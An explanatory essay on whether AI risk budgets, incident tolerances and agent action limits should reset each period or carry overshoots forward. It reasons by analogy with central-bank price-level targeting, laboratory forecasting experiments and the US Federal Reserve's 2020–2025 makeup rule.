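# Should AI risk budgets reset each period or carry past overshoots forward?

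## What resetting and carrying over mean

A risk budget is a stated maximum of risk, incidents or irreversible exposure that an AI system, its operator or its developer may use up. Developers, regulators and operators set these budgets for a period, a session or a release. An overshoot is the amount by which someone exceeds the budget. After an overshoot, whoever set the budget can reset the count to zero when the next period begins, or carry the overshoot forward by subtracting it from what the system may do later. A central bank faces the same choice when it misses its inflation target and must either forgive the miss or try to offset it.

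For AI, the choice comes up in three places. The first is deployment risk, the chance that building or releasing a model ends in disaster. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would let the US government hold each leading AI company to less than 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

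An incident tolerance, which is more familiar, is the number of collisions, outages or harmful outputs that a regulator or operator accepts in a period before stepping in.

Budgets also apply to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do things like send email, move money and delete files. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that limits a single agent's individual actions (in one example, at most $200 per transfer) and its totals across actions (at most three emails sent). The monitor intervenes once the accumulated count passes a threshold. For groups of agents, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes one shared running balance for everything an owner's agents do.

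### One limit, several rules

Suppose a city allows a fleet of delivery robots 10 incidents a quarter. If the fleet has 16 in the first quarter, the overshoot is 6.

Under a reset, the count returns to zero on 1 April and the fleet may have 10 incidents in each later quarter, which makes 46 over the year. Under carry-over, the city deducts the overshoot from later limits. It can deduct all 6 at once, leaving 4 for the second quarter, or spread the deduction and allow 8 in each of the next three quarters. Either way, the total for the year is 40, four times the quarterly limit.

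Banking is the opposite case, in which unused budget carries forward. If the fleet had only 4 incidents in the first quarter, it could add the unused 6 to its second-quarter budget and have up to 16.

| Rule | Q1 (actual) | Q2 (allowed) | Q3 (allowed) | Q4 (allowed) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| Carry-over, at once | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Carry-over, spread | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
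| Banking | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The operator controls the number of incidents only indirectly, by choosing how many robots to send out, at what speed and on which streets. An allowance of 4 therefore means running the fleet cautiously enough to expect no more than 4 incidents. Economists call this extra caution makeup, which means deliberately missing a target in the opposite direction to offset an earlier miss.

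A city that adopts carry-over can deduct overshoots without also letting savings be banked. It has to decide how to handle an overshoot larger than the next allowance. After 25 incidents in the first quarter, for example, 5 would still be left to deduct even if the second quarter had none. It also has to decide whether overshoots carry into the next year. If the city clears overshoots every January, it has carry-over within the year and a reset between years, so the 16 incidents would not reduce the next quarter's allowance if they fell in the last quarter.

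Banking and makeup both let a good period offset a bad one. Error cancellation does the same with single decisions, letting very safe ones offset unsafe ones. It is harder to defend, because if an agent deletes a customer's database, handling ninety-nine other requests with needless caution does not make the deletion any less harmful.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether its window is fixed or rolling. A fixed window restarts on set dates, and its well-known weakness is that incidents can cluster around those dates without breaking the limit. For example, 10 incidents in the last week of March and 10 more in the first week of April both comply with the quarterly limit, even though 20 happened in two weeks. A rolling window, as described by Nobl9, which sells software for tracking the reliability of online services, has a constant length and keeps moving forward, so the oldest data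 drop out as new data come in.

In the example, a rolling window is closer to a delayed reset than to a mild form of carry-over. Suppose the 16 incidents fell evenly over a first quarter of 90 days and the limit is now 10 in any 90 days. The fleet must go about 39 days without an incident before enough old ones have dropped out of the window to leave room for a new one. Room for another then opens up every five or six days, and by the end of the second quarter the fleet can have had its full 10. The year's total can still reach 46. With a longer window, such as a limit of 40 in any 365 days, the 16 incidents leave room for 24 in the rest of the year, just as carry-over would.

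### What the budget counts

Incidents that have already happened are the simplest thing to count. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from its handbook on keeping online services running, gives the standard example from software. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully and receives 3 million requests in four weeks, it has an "error budget" of 3,000 failures. One outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half of it. Those failures have been counted and their harm is over, whether or not the rule carries them into the next period.

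Budgets for catastrophic risk have to count estimated probability instead of incidents, because the first incident may be irreversible. The AI Futures Project argues that assessing afterwards does not work in such cases, and would have several assessors each estimate a company's risk for a specific future period, then take a weighted average. An overshoot in estimated risk is an odd thing to carry forward. If the assessors put a company at 3% for July and nothing goes wrong, the excess leaves no damage behind, and some would say that nothing should carry over. The estimate can also change in hindsight. A discovery in September may raise the July estimate from 0.8% to 2%, and a carry-over rule must state whether the difference counts against the company's later budget.

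Some AI risk budgets avoid the problem by capping the level of risk at any moment instead of a total that accumulates over time. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for continuously estimating an AI system's risk, defines the budget as the sum of the maximum risks allowed for data, hardware and models. The system is acceptable as long as its current estimated risk does not exceed that sum. A system that goes over the limit on Tuesday is compliant again once it is back under on Wednesday, so the cap has the same effect as an instant reset.

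A budget can also count outstanding exposure, meaning losses that past actions may still cause and that nobody has reversed. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler build their proposal on this quantity. In their example, fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, while the firm that owns them tolerates $250,000 of outstanding exposure over a trading day. A trusted program outside the agents' control charges the budget for the loss likely to remain from each order after cancellation, refunds and other remedies, and refuses any order that would push the balance over the limit. A signed long-term contract therefore uses much more of the budget than a cancelled draft. When an agent cancels an order or a remedy succeeds, the program reverses the charge.

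Past exposure matters here because some of it is still open. A contract signed at eleven at night binds the firm the next morning, so a count that resets to zero at midnight would understate what the firm can lose. Once the exposure has closed, there is nothing left to carry over. This reasoning doesn't apply to a count of failed web requests, because last month's failures pose no further danger. Much of the disagreement about resets comes from people having different quantities in mind.

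### How small hazards add up

The case for watching totals rests on compounding. Hazard is the chance that the harm occurs in a given period, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard is h in every period, the chance of getting through n periods unharmed is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the chance of harm at some point is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

At 1% a year, the cumulative risk over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because the risk in later years counts only if the earlier years passed safely. Over a century, the same annual risk gives a cumulative risk of about 63%.

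*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the continuous version of the formula. The monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. This version suits a budget well because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added together, so a regulator could subtract each month's hazard from the budget.

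Gan's model also shows that a monthly limit can allow a high total risk even if nobody ever exceeds it. The model follows AI development from the full automation of software engineering to systems that outperform top human experts, a period of at most 30 months. Three companies together must keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month. If they stayed exactly at that ceiling for all 30 months, they would comply every month and still reach a 77.2% probability of catastrophe. The policies that Gan simulates lead to much lower probabilities, 8% in one case, because they keep the hazard below the ceiling for most of the period, but the ceiling doesn't require this. Gan observes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly.

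An overshoot adds to the total risk. Suppose the ten-year plan allows 1% a year, but the first year runs at 6%. If the regulator then resets the budget and the other nine years go to plan, the probability over the decade, seen from the start, is about 14% instead of 9.6%.

### The two starting intuitions

Those who favour a reset argue that the 16 incidents have already happened and that having fewer in spring will not undo them. Suppose the city settled on 10 by weighing the harm of one more incident against the value of the deliveries. Neither has changed on 1 April, so holding the fleet to 4 would mean giving up deliveries that the city itself values more than avoiding the extra incidents. Economists call the general principle "bygones are bygones", which holds that past misses should not change present policy unless they change present conditions.

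Sixteen incidents may be a sign that the robots are more dangerous than the city thought. They may also be bad luck, since a fleet whose true average is 10 will have 16 or more in roughly one quarter out of twenty if incidents are independent. If the city finds a faulty sensor, it should have the sensor repaired, and it may have to ground the whole fleet until then, which is stricter than any deduction. After the repair, it has no reason to keep restricting the robots. Under a reset, the city can therefore still respond strictly to what the overshoot reveals or leaves behind, but it ignores the number itself.

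The opposing intuition is that a regulator who forgives every excess has not limited the total. A fleet with 16 incidents every quarter starts each quarter with a clean record but ends the year with 64. If residents accepted the robots expecting about 40 incidents a year, they got more than they agreed to. Carry-over also encourages caution in advance, because an operator who expects a winter overshoot to reduce its business in the spring has a reason to avoid one.

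That second argument depends on credibility, meaning how strongly others believe that a promised action will be taken. In January the city benefits from announcing that it will deduct any excess. By April the announcement has already worked or failed, and carrying it out only reduces deliveries. This is called time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when announced is no longer best when it is due. An operator who expects the city to relent will not be deterred. The city could bind itself by law, or it could use a fine, which deters without making this quarter's allowance depend on the last quarter. Deterrence is therefore an argument for some consequence, but not necessarily for carry-over.

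The remaining dispute depends largely on how the city arrived at 10. If 10 is what its hospitals and repair crews can cope with in a quarter, a reset makes sense because the load from the winter has passed. If the city started with a limit of 40 a year and divided by four, the quarterly figure was only a way to pace the annual one, and forgiving the 6 means abandoning the annual limit, which is the one the city cared about.

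### Where the evidence comes from

Few published works on AI discuss this question in these terms. Gan comes close by comparing a monthly ceiling with a cumulative budget, and notes that later safety research cannot erase an earlier violation of the ceiling. But the model is designed to find policies that never break the ceiling, and it does not cover what a regulator should do after a breach.

The wider literature on AI risk management has barely reached this question. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with industries that state their risk limits as rates. US aviation allows a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and the UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability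 thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't add up risk over time, so there is no overshoot to carry forward. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers' safety frameworks often omit or only imply how to add separate risks together, and they list the build-up of risk across the industry as an open problem.

The evidence therefore has to come from existing rules that either reset or carry over, whether or not their writers argued for that choice. For instance, the AI Futures Project proposes a monthly cap with no deduction from later months when one month exceeds it, so as written, the budget resets.

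## Price-level targets: the case for making up past misses

Central banks announce a numerical target and regularly miss it, so economists have argued for decades over whether to start fresh after a miss or make up for it later. The target is usually for inflation, the percentage by which average prices rise in a year, and is often 2%. Central banks influence inflation mainly through interest rates. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows price rises, and lower rates do the opposite.

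Inflation targeting resets each year, because the bank aims for 2% whatever happened the year before. Suppose a basket of household goods costs $100 and inflation is 1%, so the basket costs $101 a year later instead of $102. If the bank hits 2% every year after that, the basket rises to about $103 the next year and stays about a dollar cheaper than planned.

Under price-level targeting, the bank tries to keep the basket's price on a set path of $102, $104.04, $106.12 and so on. After the 1% year, it has to get the price from $101 to $104.04, which takes inflation of about 3%. This is carry-over, and the extra percentage point is the makeup. The rule works in both directions, so after a year of 4% inflation the bank has to aim for roughly zero.

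Average-inflation targeting is a compromise in which the central bank aims for average inflation of 2% over several years. A miss stops mattering once it drops out of the average, as in a rolling window. The US Federal Reserve adopted a version of this in 2020.

### How far forgotten misses drift

Small misses add up under a reset. Suppose the bank misses its target by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each miss is independent of the others. After n years, the gap between prices and the planned path is the sum of n misses. Because the variances of independent misses add, the gap has a standard deviation of √n points, or 5 points after 25 years. Someone who had retired on a fixed monthly pension at the start would then have about a one in three chance of facing prices more than 5% above or below the planned path.

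Suppose the bank makes up each miss in full the following year. The gap between the price level and its target at the end of any year is then just that year's miss, so its standard deviation stays at 1 point however long the rule runs. But inflation becomes more volatile, because each year's rate now differs from 2% by that year's miss minus the previous year's. This doubles the variance of inflation and raises its standard deviation to 1.41 points.

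The bank can also make up its misses slowly. If it closes a fraction m of the remaining gap each year, the variance of the gap settles at 1/(1 − (1 − m)²) and the variance of yearly inflation at 2/(2 − m).

| Share of the gap made up each year | Standard deviation of yearly inflation | Standard deviation of the price gap after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (reset) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| A quarter | 1.07 | 1.51 |
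| Half | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| All | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Making up a quarter of the gap each year removes 70% of the drift and makes yearly inflation only 7% more variable. By this arithmetic, how fast to make up the gap matters almost as much as whether to make it up at all.

Real misses are not always independent. Svensson (2019), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for the Federal Reserve*, agrees that the price level should in principle drift without limit under inflation targeting, but points out that Canada's stayed very close to a 2% path into 2014, although the Bank of Canada never targeted one. The shocks may have been small and balanced, or the bank may have unintentionally corrected past errors by changing interest rates gradually. In Sweden, by contrast, inflation kept falling short of the target, and misses in the same direction accumulate much faster than random ones. A shortfall of half a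 percentage point every year adds up to more than 12 points after 25 years.

### Why a believed promise helps now

Standard models assume that society dislikes unstable inflation and unstable output, but they don't count any harm from prices being off their path, so drift alone doesn't settle the question. On those terms, making up past misses seems purely harmful. Svensson nevertheless argued in 1999 that society could do better by giving the central bank a price-level target, and called the gain a "free lunch". Yetman (2005) recounts in *The Credibility of the Monetary Policy "Free Lunch"* that Svensson's original result needed booms and slumps to be persistent. David Vestin later found stronger support in a model where firms look ahead when they set prices.

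That model rests on one equation:

π = β·E(next π) + κx + u

Here π is inflation, E(next π) is the inflation people expect next period, and β is a number just below 1. The output gap x measures how far production is above or below normal, κ measures how strongly that gap affects prices, and u is a shock such as a jump in energy costs. Expected inflation appears in the equation because changing prices is costly, so a firm setting its prices now has to consider what everyone else will be charging later.

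Suppose energy costs would push prices up by an extra 1% if firms expected inflation to be back on target next year. If the bank instead promises to reverse half of any excess each year, and firms believe it, they expect competitors' prices to fall back towards the path. They therefore raise their own prices by less, even before the bank acts. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the extra rise is two-thirds of 1%, which is the original 1% minus the one-third of 1% that firms expect to be reversed next year.

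This changes the table's figures for half makeup. If a shock of this kind arrives every year, the standard deviation of yearly inflation falls from 1.15 to 0.77 when people believe the bank will carry out the makeup. That is lower than the 1.00 under a reset where the bank leaves demand alone. The bank also needs only a third as much pressure on demand to carry out the makeup. A bank that resets could match the 0.77 by restraining demand whenever costs rise, but demand would then swing about 20% more than under the makeup.

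The promise is most valuable when the bank has run out of other tools. Interest rates cannot go far below zero, since people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money on deposit. In a slump with rates at zero, expected inflation of 1% makes the real cost of borrowing −1%. If people believe the bank will make up the shortfall with inflation of 3%, the real cost falls to −3% and borrowing becomes more attractive, even though the bank hasn't changed its rate. Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford made the influential version of this argument in 2003.

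All of this depends on credibility. Svensson expects that people would believe a central bank would make up past misses only after watching it do so for some time. There is little experience to draw on, since Sweden in the 1930s may be the only country to have explicitly targeted the price level. The Bank of Canada considered it in 2011 and declined, partly because the gains in its models relied on the assumption that people understood the rule and trusted the bank to follow it.

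### The temptation to forget

A year after the energy shock, firms have already held back their price rises because they believed the bank would make up for the overshoot, so the bank has had its benefit. Keeping its promise now means pushing inflation below 2%, which reduces output and employment, and the bank would do better to announce that it will leave the overshoot uncorrected. *Limited Commitment, Endogenous Credibility and the Challenges of Price-level Targeting* (Cateau and Shukayev, 2018) describes this time inconsistency as an incentive to surprise the public once the shock has passed. Firms that expect the surprise will not hold back their price rises in the first place.

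The gold standard gives some idea of how governments behave in this position. Governments on the gold standard fixed the value of their currencies in gold. Many suspended the link during the First World War, and prices rose. Returning at the old rate meant forcing prices back down to make up for several years of inflation at once. Britain did this in 1925. France returned at a lower rate and so let the past inflation stand. Masson and Shukayev (2008), in *Are Bygones not Bygones?*, report that by 1929 French output was 50% above its 1920 level and British output only 7% above. Yetman adds that British unemployment rose from under 5% to a peak of more than 20%. The comparison is rough, because France also had more to rebuild after the war. In theory, returning to the old rate should have done little economic harm if people had fully believed it would happen. Masson and Shukayev suspect that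 the long delay and the public debate over the rate weakened that belief.

They conclude that a price-level target in practice would come with an escape clause that lets the bank abandon the old price path under a set condition and start a new one from current prices. In their model, the bank does this if output would otherwise fall a certain amount below normal and resetting would help. They calibrated the shocks to Canadian inflation and found that the same clause can lead to two different outcomes, depending on what the public expects.

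| Fall in output that triggers a reset | Chance of a reset per quarter, public doubtful | Added output volatility, public doubtful | Chance of a reset per quarter, public trusting | Added output volatility, public trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 27% | 5.4% | 27% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 54% | 12.3% | 43% |

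With a 5% trigger for the escape clause, the central bank never resets its price-level target if the public trusts it. If the public has doubts, the bank resets in only 0.4% of quarters, but output is still 30% more volatile than under a price-level target with no escape clause.

Both outcomes are self-fulfilling. When prices are above the path and people expect a reset, they don't expect prices to come back down, so firms don't restrain their prices. The bank then has to reduce output more to return to the path, which brings output closer to the level that triggers a reset and makes the reset more likely. Masson and Shukayev considered forbidding resets altogether, but thought that nobody would believe the ban if keeping it meant a deep slump.

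In Cateau and Shukayev's model, the bank resets when the expected cost to society of returning to the old path exceeds a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is above 1.6% of annual output, the bank never resets. Below 0.4%, it resets often, and at zero the promise has no effect. In between, high and low credibility are both possible. At a tolerance of 0.6%, inflation is 41% more volatile than under a fully binding promise if credibility is high, and 45% more volatile if it is low.

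The paper also compares these deliberate resets with random ones, which do much less damage. If resets are random, the bank can reset with a probability of up to 49% every quarter and still keep half the benefit of a binding promise. If the bank chooses when to reset, half the benefit is gone once the probability reaches 12% with low credibility, or 18% with high credibility. For the bank to keep three-quarters of the benefit, people must expect the path to last five or six years (the paper gives both figures) under deliberate resets, compared with about a year under random ones. Deliberate resets do more damage because they come after large misses, when people most need to believe that the bank will make up the miss.

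How the bank defines the target also matters. Yetman tested a rule that adjusts each year's inflation target by the previous year's miss, so that a bank that overshoots by 1 point aims for 1% instead of 2% the next year. The arithmetic is the same as for a price-level target, and a regulator would deduct an overshoot from the next quarter's allowance in the same way. In Yetman's model, the rule performs worse than either a price-level target or a plain inflation target. A bank that aims at the price level considers how its choice today will change what people expect tomorrow, while a bank that aims at a yearly figure, even an adjusted one, treats those expectations as given and so makes poorer use of them. This problem disappears if people form their expectations only from the past, but the main advantage of making up past misses disappears too.

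Honkapohja and Mitra (2018), in *Price Level Targeting with Evolving Credibility*, modelled a public that gives more weight to the target price path when forecasts based on it have been accurate. If the central bank keeps the path secret, price-level targeting recovers from large shocks less reliably than inflation targeting. If it publishes the path, even a little initial trust greatly improves recovery, as long as the path doesn't start too far above current prices. They think this helps explain why Sweden's attempts to stabilise prices went badly in the 1920s but well in the 1930s.

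### What people do in the laboratory

Few countries have tried price-level targeting, so economists have studied it in experiments. Participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy and earn more money for more accurate forecasts. A computer uses the forecasts to work out what happens next, so participants' beliefs affect prices, as they do in a real economy.

In *What to Target?*, Salle (2021) recruited 247 people from the University of Amsterdam's pool of student participants and put most of them in groups of seven. Each group forecast inflation for 60 periods under one of six rules, with a target of 2.5%. A persistent shock pushed inflation down for the first half of the session and then faded.

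Price-level targeting clearly performed best. Inflation averaged 2.5%, and the price gap had closed by the end. Under inflation targeting, inflation fell short by about 1.5 points on average, and prices finished at 42% of the level they would have reached on target. Targeting the average of two periods did no better than inflation targeting unless the bank also reacted about four times as strongly to misses, in which case the average shortfall was about 0.2 points. Theory predicted that lengthening the average to four periods would make inflation more stable, but it became less stable because participants struggled to take so many past periods into account.

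Salle also had the bank remind participants of the target whenever their forecasts fell too low. The reminders made virtually no difference to inflation. Salle writes that participants "need to see it to believe it": the reminders moved long-run forecasts about 0.2 points closer to the target, mostly when inflation was already rising.

Kostyshyna, Petersen and Yang (2025), in *History-dependent monetary policy*, found almost the opposite. Their 252 undergraduates in Canada and the United States forecast both inflation and output for 50 periods, again in groups of seven, with six groups under each rule. The economy was fairly calm until period 20, when a severe slump pushed interest rates to their lower limit. The shock itself was over by period 23. The study scored each rule by its loss, which combines misses in inflation and output with swings in interest rates. If everyone had forecast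 rationally, the loss should have been about 9% smaller under price-level targeting than under inflation targeting.

| Rule | Loss in periods 1–19 | Loss in periods 20–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | 170 | 181 |
| Average over 4 periods | 154 | 182 |
| Average over 10 periods | 152 | 203 |
| Price-level target | 213 | 39 billion |
| Price-level target with published forecasts | 131 | 169 (3,435 with one failed session) |

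All six groups under the plain price-level target fell into a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices led people to expect further falls, and the bank could not cut rates to stop it. Participants were supposed to reason that the further prices fell, the more inflation the bank would have to create later. Instead, they expected the recent trend to continue. Under every rule, over 90% of participants based their forecasts on past data, and fewer than 5% forecast rationally. Under the 10-period average, the problem was milder. The bank kept rates low to make up for the slump, participants saw inflation rising and expected more, and inflation overshot.

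The most encouraging result, in the last row, comes from a follow-up in which the bank told participants whether prices were above or below the path. It also published its own forecasts of inflation and output for the next five periods, so participants did not have to work out for themselves how it would make up past misses. Five of the six groups were then very stable and did better than under inflation targeting.

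The two experiments probably got different results because their simulated economies differ. Salle's leaves out output and the costs of changing prices, and it puts a floor under inflation to rule out deflationary spirals. As long as interest rates have room to move, the whole of the last price gap feeds into current inflation, whatever people forecast, so participants quickly see the makeup happen. In the economy Kostyshyna and colleagues used, the bank has to influence prices through spending, and pessimistic forecasts reduce both spending and prices. Makeup works there only if people believe in it before they have seen it.

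*Price-Level Targeting and Inflation Expectations* (2025) describes a third experiment, which suddenly switched participants from an inflation target to a price-level target. Participants understood that prices would return to the path but did not fully use this in their forecasts. Together, the experiments suggest that a makeup rule can work with ordinary people if they see it in action or receive a plain forecast of what it implies. Announcing the rule is not enough, and a makeup rule that fails in a crisis can do far more damage than resetting each period.

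### Applying the argument to a risk limit

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their results to a limit on risk or incidents is an analogy. The analogy depends on whether the harm comes from the total over time, whether anyone acts on the promise of later caution, whether there is room to be safer than the limit, and whether misses do harm in only one direction.

The drift argument applies only if the total matters in its own right, as it does to a pensioner. For the delivery robots, with their limit of 10 incidents a quarter, the total doesn't matter in this way if every incident does about the same harm, so the case for a reset stands. Making up for past overshoots is useful when harm grows faster than the number of incidents. This might be true of leaked personal records, since criminals can combine separate leaks to impersonate someone.

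The expectations argument applies less directly to AI risk budgets. A promise of lower inflation works by changing the prices that firms set today, but promising caution in spring doesn't repair a worn sensor in winter. It can only affect how the operator chooses to run the fleet. In one way, the city's promise is easier to keep credible than a central bank's, because the city has to convince only one company, which can look up its next allowance. A central bank has to convince millions of households, which must work out what a price path means for inflation.

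The problem with escape clauses does apply here, and could be worse. The city will be most tempted to relent after the largest overshoot, when the deduction would take away the most deliveries. Expectations could again be self-fulfilling. An operator that expects the city to relent has no reason to keep spare vans for a quarter with fewer robots. Enforcing the deduction would then leave customers without deliveries, so the city relents. If the operator expects enforcement instead, it keeps the vans, and the city can enforce the deduction with little disruption to customers.

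Making up past overshoots also requires room below the limit. The price-level targets in Kostyshyna and colleagues' experiment failed when the bank could not cut rates any further, and risk similarly cannot fall below zero. Suppose assessors put an AI company at 4% existential risk for one month, against a 1% limit like the one the AI Futures Project proposes. Offsetting the excess would take at least three months at zero risk. The company can stop training new models, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so some of its risk may continue whatever it does. It could then stay over budget indefinitely, and carrying forward an overshoot it can't make up gives it no reason to be more careful.

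The greatest difference is that inflation does harm when it is either too high or too low, whereas a quarter with too few incidents harms nobody, except through deliveries the operator gave up to achieve it. A central bank's rule treats high and low misses alike, so copying it in full would also let operators bank unused incidents for later quarters. But if the city deducts overshoots and gives no credit for quarters under the limit, random variation counts against the operator. A fleet whose true average is exactly 10 incidents a quarter will go over the limit in some quarters and under it in others. Its overshoots alone will average about 1.25 a quarter, so it would lose an eighth of its allowance to chance. To avoid that, the city could deduct only overshoots that are unlikely to be chance, such as those in quarters with 16 or more incidents.

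## The Federal Reserve's makeup rule, 2020 to 2025

The only large recent trial of a makeup rule outside the laboratory began on 27 August 2020, when Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, announced that the Fed would seek inflation that averages 2% over time. After a period below 2%, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while. Since announcing its 2% target in 2012, the Fed had usually not tried to make up for past misses. Economists call the new strategy flexible average inflation targeting.

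### What the Fed promised

Powell (2020), in *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, traced the change to a fall in the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy runs at full strength with stable inflation. Fed officials' median estimate of it had dropped from 4.25% in 2012 to 2.5%, so they would have much less room to cut rates in a slump before reaching zero.

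Low inflation made the problem worse. Lenders and borrowers build expected inflation into interest rates, so if people come to expect 1.5% instead of 2%, the neutral rate drops by another half point and the Fed loses that much room to cut rates. Under a plain 2% target, inflation would fall short in slumps and only get back to 2% in good times, so it would average below 2%. Allowing inflation above 2% in good times was supposed to bring the average back up.

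The Fed attached no numbers to this promise. Powell declined to tie it to a formula, so nobody outside the Fed could say how many years the average covered, how far above 2% "moderately" meant or how long "for some time" would last. The Fed also did not promise to make up for periods of inflation above 2%. Powell said only that it would act if inflationary pressure became excessive.

The starting date alone made a large difference to how much extra inflation the Fed had to create. Inflation averaged about 1.4% a year between 2012 and 2019, which left prices about 4% below a 2% path drawn from 2012. The Fed therefore had about four percentage points to make up if it was counting from 2012, and less than one if it was counting from January 2020.

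Scott Sumner, an economist who writes the blog The Money Illusion, assumed that the Fed was counting inflation from January 2020 to January 2030, so its preferred price index had to rise from 110.917 to 135.207. In August 2020, the difference in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds suggested that investors expected inflation of about 1.5% a year, which Sumner estimated would leave the index almost 6% short in 2030. This measure of expectations is rough, because the difference in yield also depends on how easily investors can trade each kind of bond.

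### The inflation that followed

The Fed's preferred price index covers personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The table shows the index's approximate annual averages, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. It also compares the cost of a basket of goods priced at $100 in 2019 with what the basket would have cost if prices had risen 2% a year.

| Year | PCE inflation | Cost of the basket | Cost on a 2% path | Gap |
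|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1% | $101.10 | $102.00 | −0.9% |
| 2021 | 4.1% | $105.20 | $104.00 | +1.2% |
| 2022 | 6.6% | $112.20 | $106.10 | +5.7% |
| 2023 | 3.8% | $116.50 | $108.20 | +7.6% |
| 2024 | 2.6% | $119.50 | $110.40 | +8.2% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | $122.60 | $112.60 | +8.9% |

By 2025, prices were almost 9% above the path. Starting the path in 2012 roughly halves the excess, because the shortfall of the 2010s offsets part of it.

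The Fed raised its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, beginning in March 2022, and inflation came down. The Fed didn't try to bring prices back to the path. In January 2022, before the first increase, Powell told reporters there was "nothing in our framework about having inflation run below 2 percent". *The Fate of FAIT* (Beckworth and Horan, 2022) points out that Fed officials themselves projected that inflation would fall to 2% but not below it. In late 2024 the Fed cut its rate by one percentage point, although prices were still about 8% above the path.

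Fully reversing the overshoot would have been severe. Starting from the 2025 gap, prices would take more than eight years to return to the 2% path if inflation ran at 1%, and more than four years if prices didn't rise at all.

### The end of the rule

On 22 August 2025 the Fed dropped the makeup strategy and returned to a flexible 2% target that ignores past misses. Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant". The inflation that arrived within months of the 2020 announcement was neither deliberate nor moderate. Interest rates had also moved well away from zero, making the danger that prompted the rule less pressing. Powell conceded that a strategy focused on near-zero rates may have confused people about how the Fed would respond to high inflation.

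Fed economists had meanwhile found that the rule was less useful than its supporters hoped. Leduc, Paulson and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review*, summarise models in which average-inflation targeting beats a plain inflation target when rates are stuck near zero. Most of that advantage disappears if a central bank with a plain target gives suitable advance guidance on how it will set rates. The advantage also shrinks when rates are less likely to hit zero.

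The Federal Reserve did not bring back the makeup strategy in 2026. It reaffirmed the 2025 text unchanged in January and sent the same *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) to Congress in July. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair, has since asked a task force to reconsider how the Fed deals with inflation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026) for 17 June, the group may consider "the full range of ideas" but may not revisit the 2% goal.

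Inflation has picked up again. PCE prices rose 3.7% in the year to July 2026, according to WNYC's *Fed's Kevin Warsh warns inflation is too high*, and a year at that rate adds about 1.7 points to the gap. At the Federal Reserve's October press conference, Warsh said inflation had been above the goal for close to six years. The Fed's stated aim was still to return inflation to 2%, without a period below that rate.

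### Did the promise delay the response?

Some economists think the makeup promise kept the Fed from raising rates in 2021. In September 2020, the Fed said it would not raise rates until employment reached its maximum and inflation reached 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Inflation went well above 2% in March 2021. By Sumner's count, prices overtook the path from January 2020 in April, so the makeup was complete. The Fed first raised rates eleven months later.

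Beckworth and Horan say the Fed waited partly because it could not easily tell what was causing the inflation. It wanted to make up for weak demand, but pandemic shortages were raising prices at the same time. Waiting also made borrowing cheaper. With the Fed's rate near zero and expected inflation rising, the one-year real interest rate fell below −4%. Athanasios Orphanides, a former Fed economist writing in *The Next Strategy Reviews* (2025), argues that the Fed had trapped itself with its guidance about future rates.

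*Rethinking Fed operations* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, likewise argues that the promise was too vague to constrain the Fed, and that making up only for low inflation probably delayed its response to inflation in 2021. It also warns that five years of above-target inflation are eroding the Fed's credibility.

Leduc and colleagues reply that nothing in the 2020 strategy prevented a forceful response, as the later rate increases showed. Inflation also surged in most other advanced economies, whose central banks followed different strategies. Powell adds that until the end of 2021 the Fed, like most forecasters, expected inflation to fall fairly quickly without a sharp rise in rates.

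The international comparison makes it hard to blame the makeup rule for the overall surge in inflation. It is weaker evidence on whether the Fed would have acted a few months earlier under its old target. The forecasting mistake could explain much of the delay, since a central bank without a makeup rule would also wait if it expected inflation to fall on its own.

In the same 2020 statement, the Fed had changed its employment goal to respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment instead of "deviations" in either direction. Many people took this to mean that it would not raise rates merely because the job market was strong. The employment condition for the first rate increase would have delayed it even without the makeup promise. The promise probably added to the delay, but we can't tell from one episode how much.

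The evidence on credibility is more favorable to the Fed, at least up to 2025. Short-term inflation expectations rose quickly in 2021 and early 2022, but longer-term expectations stayed close to target, and Powell credits that stability with helping inflation fall without a sharp rise in unemployment.

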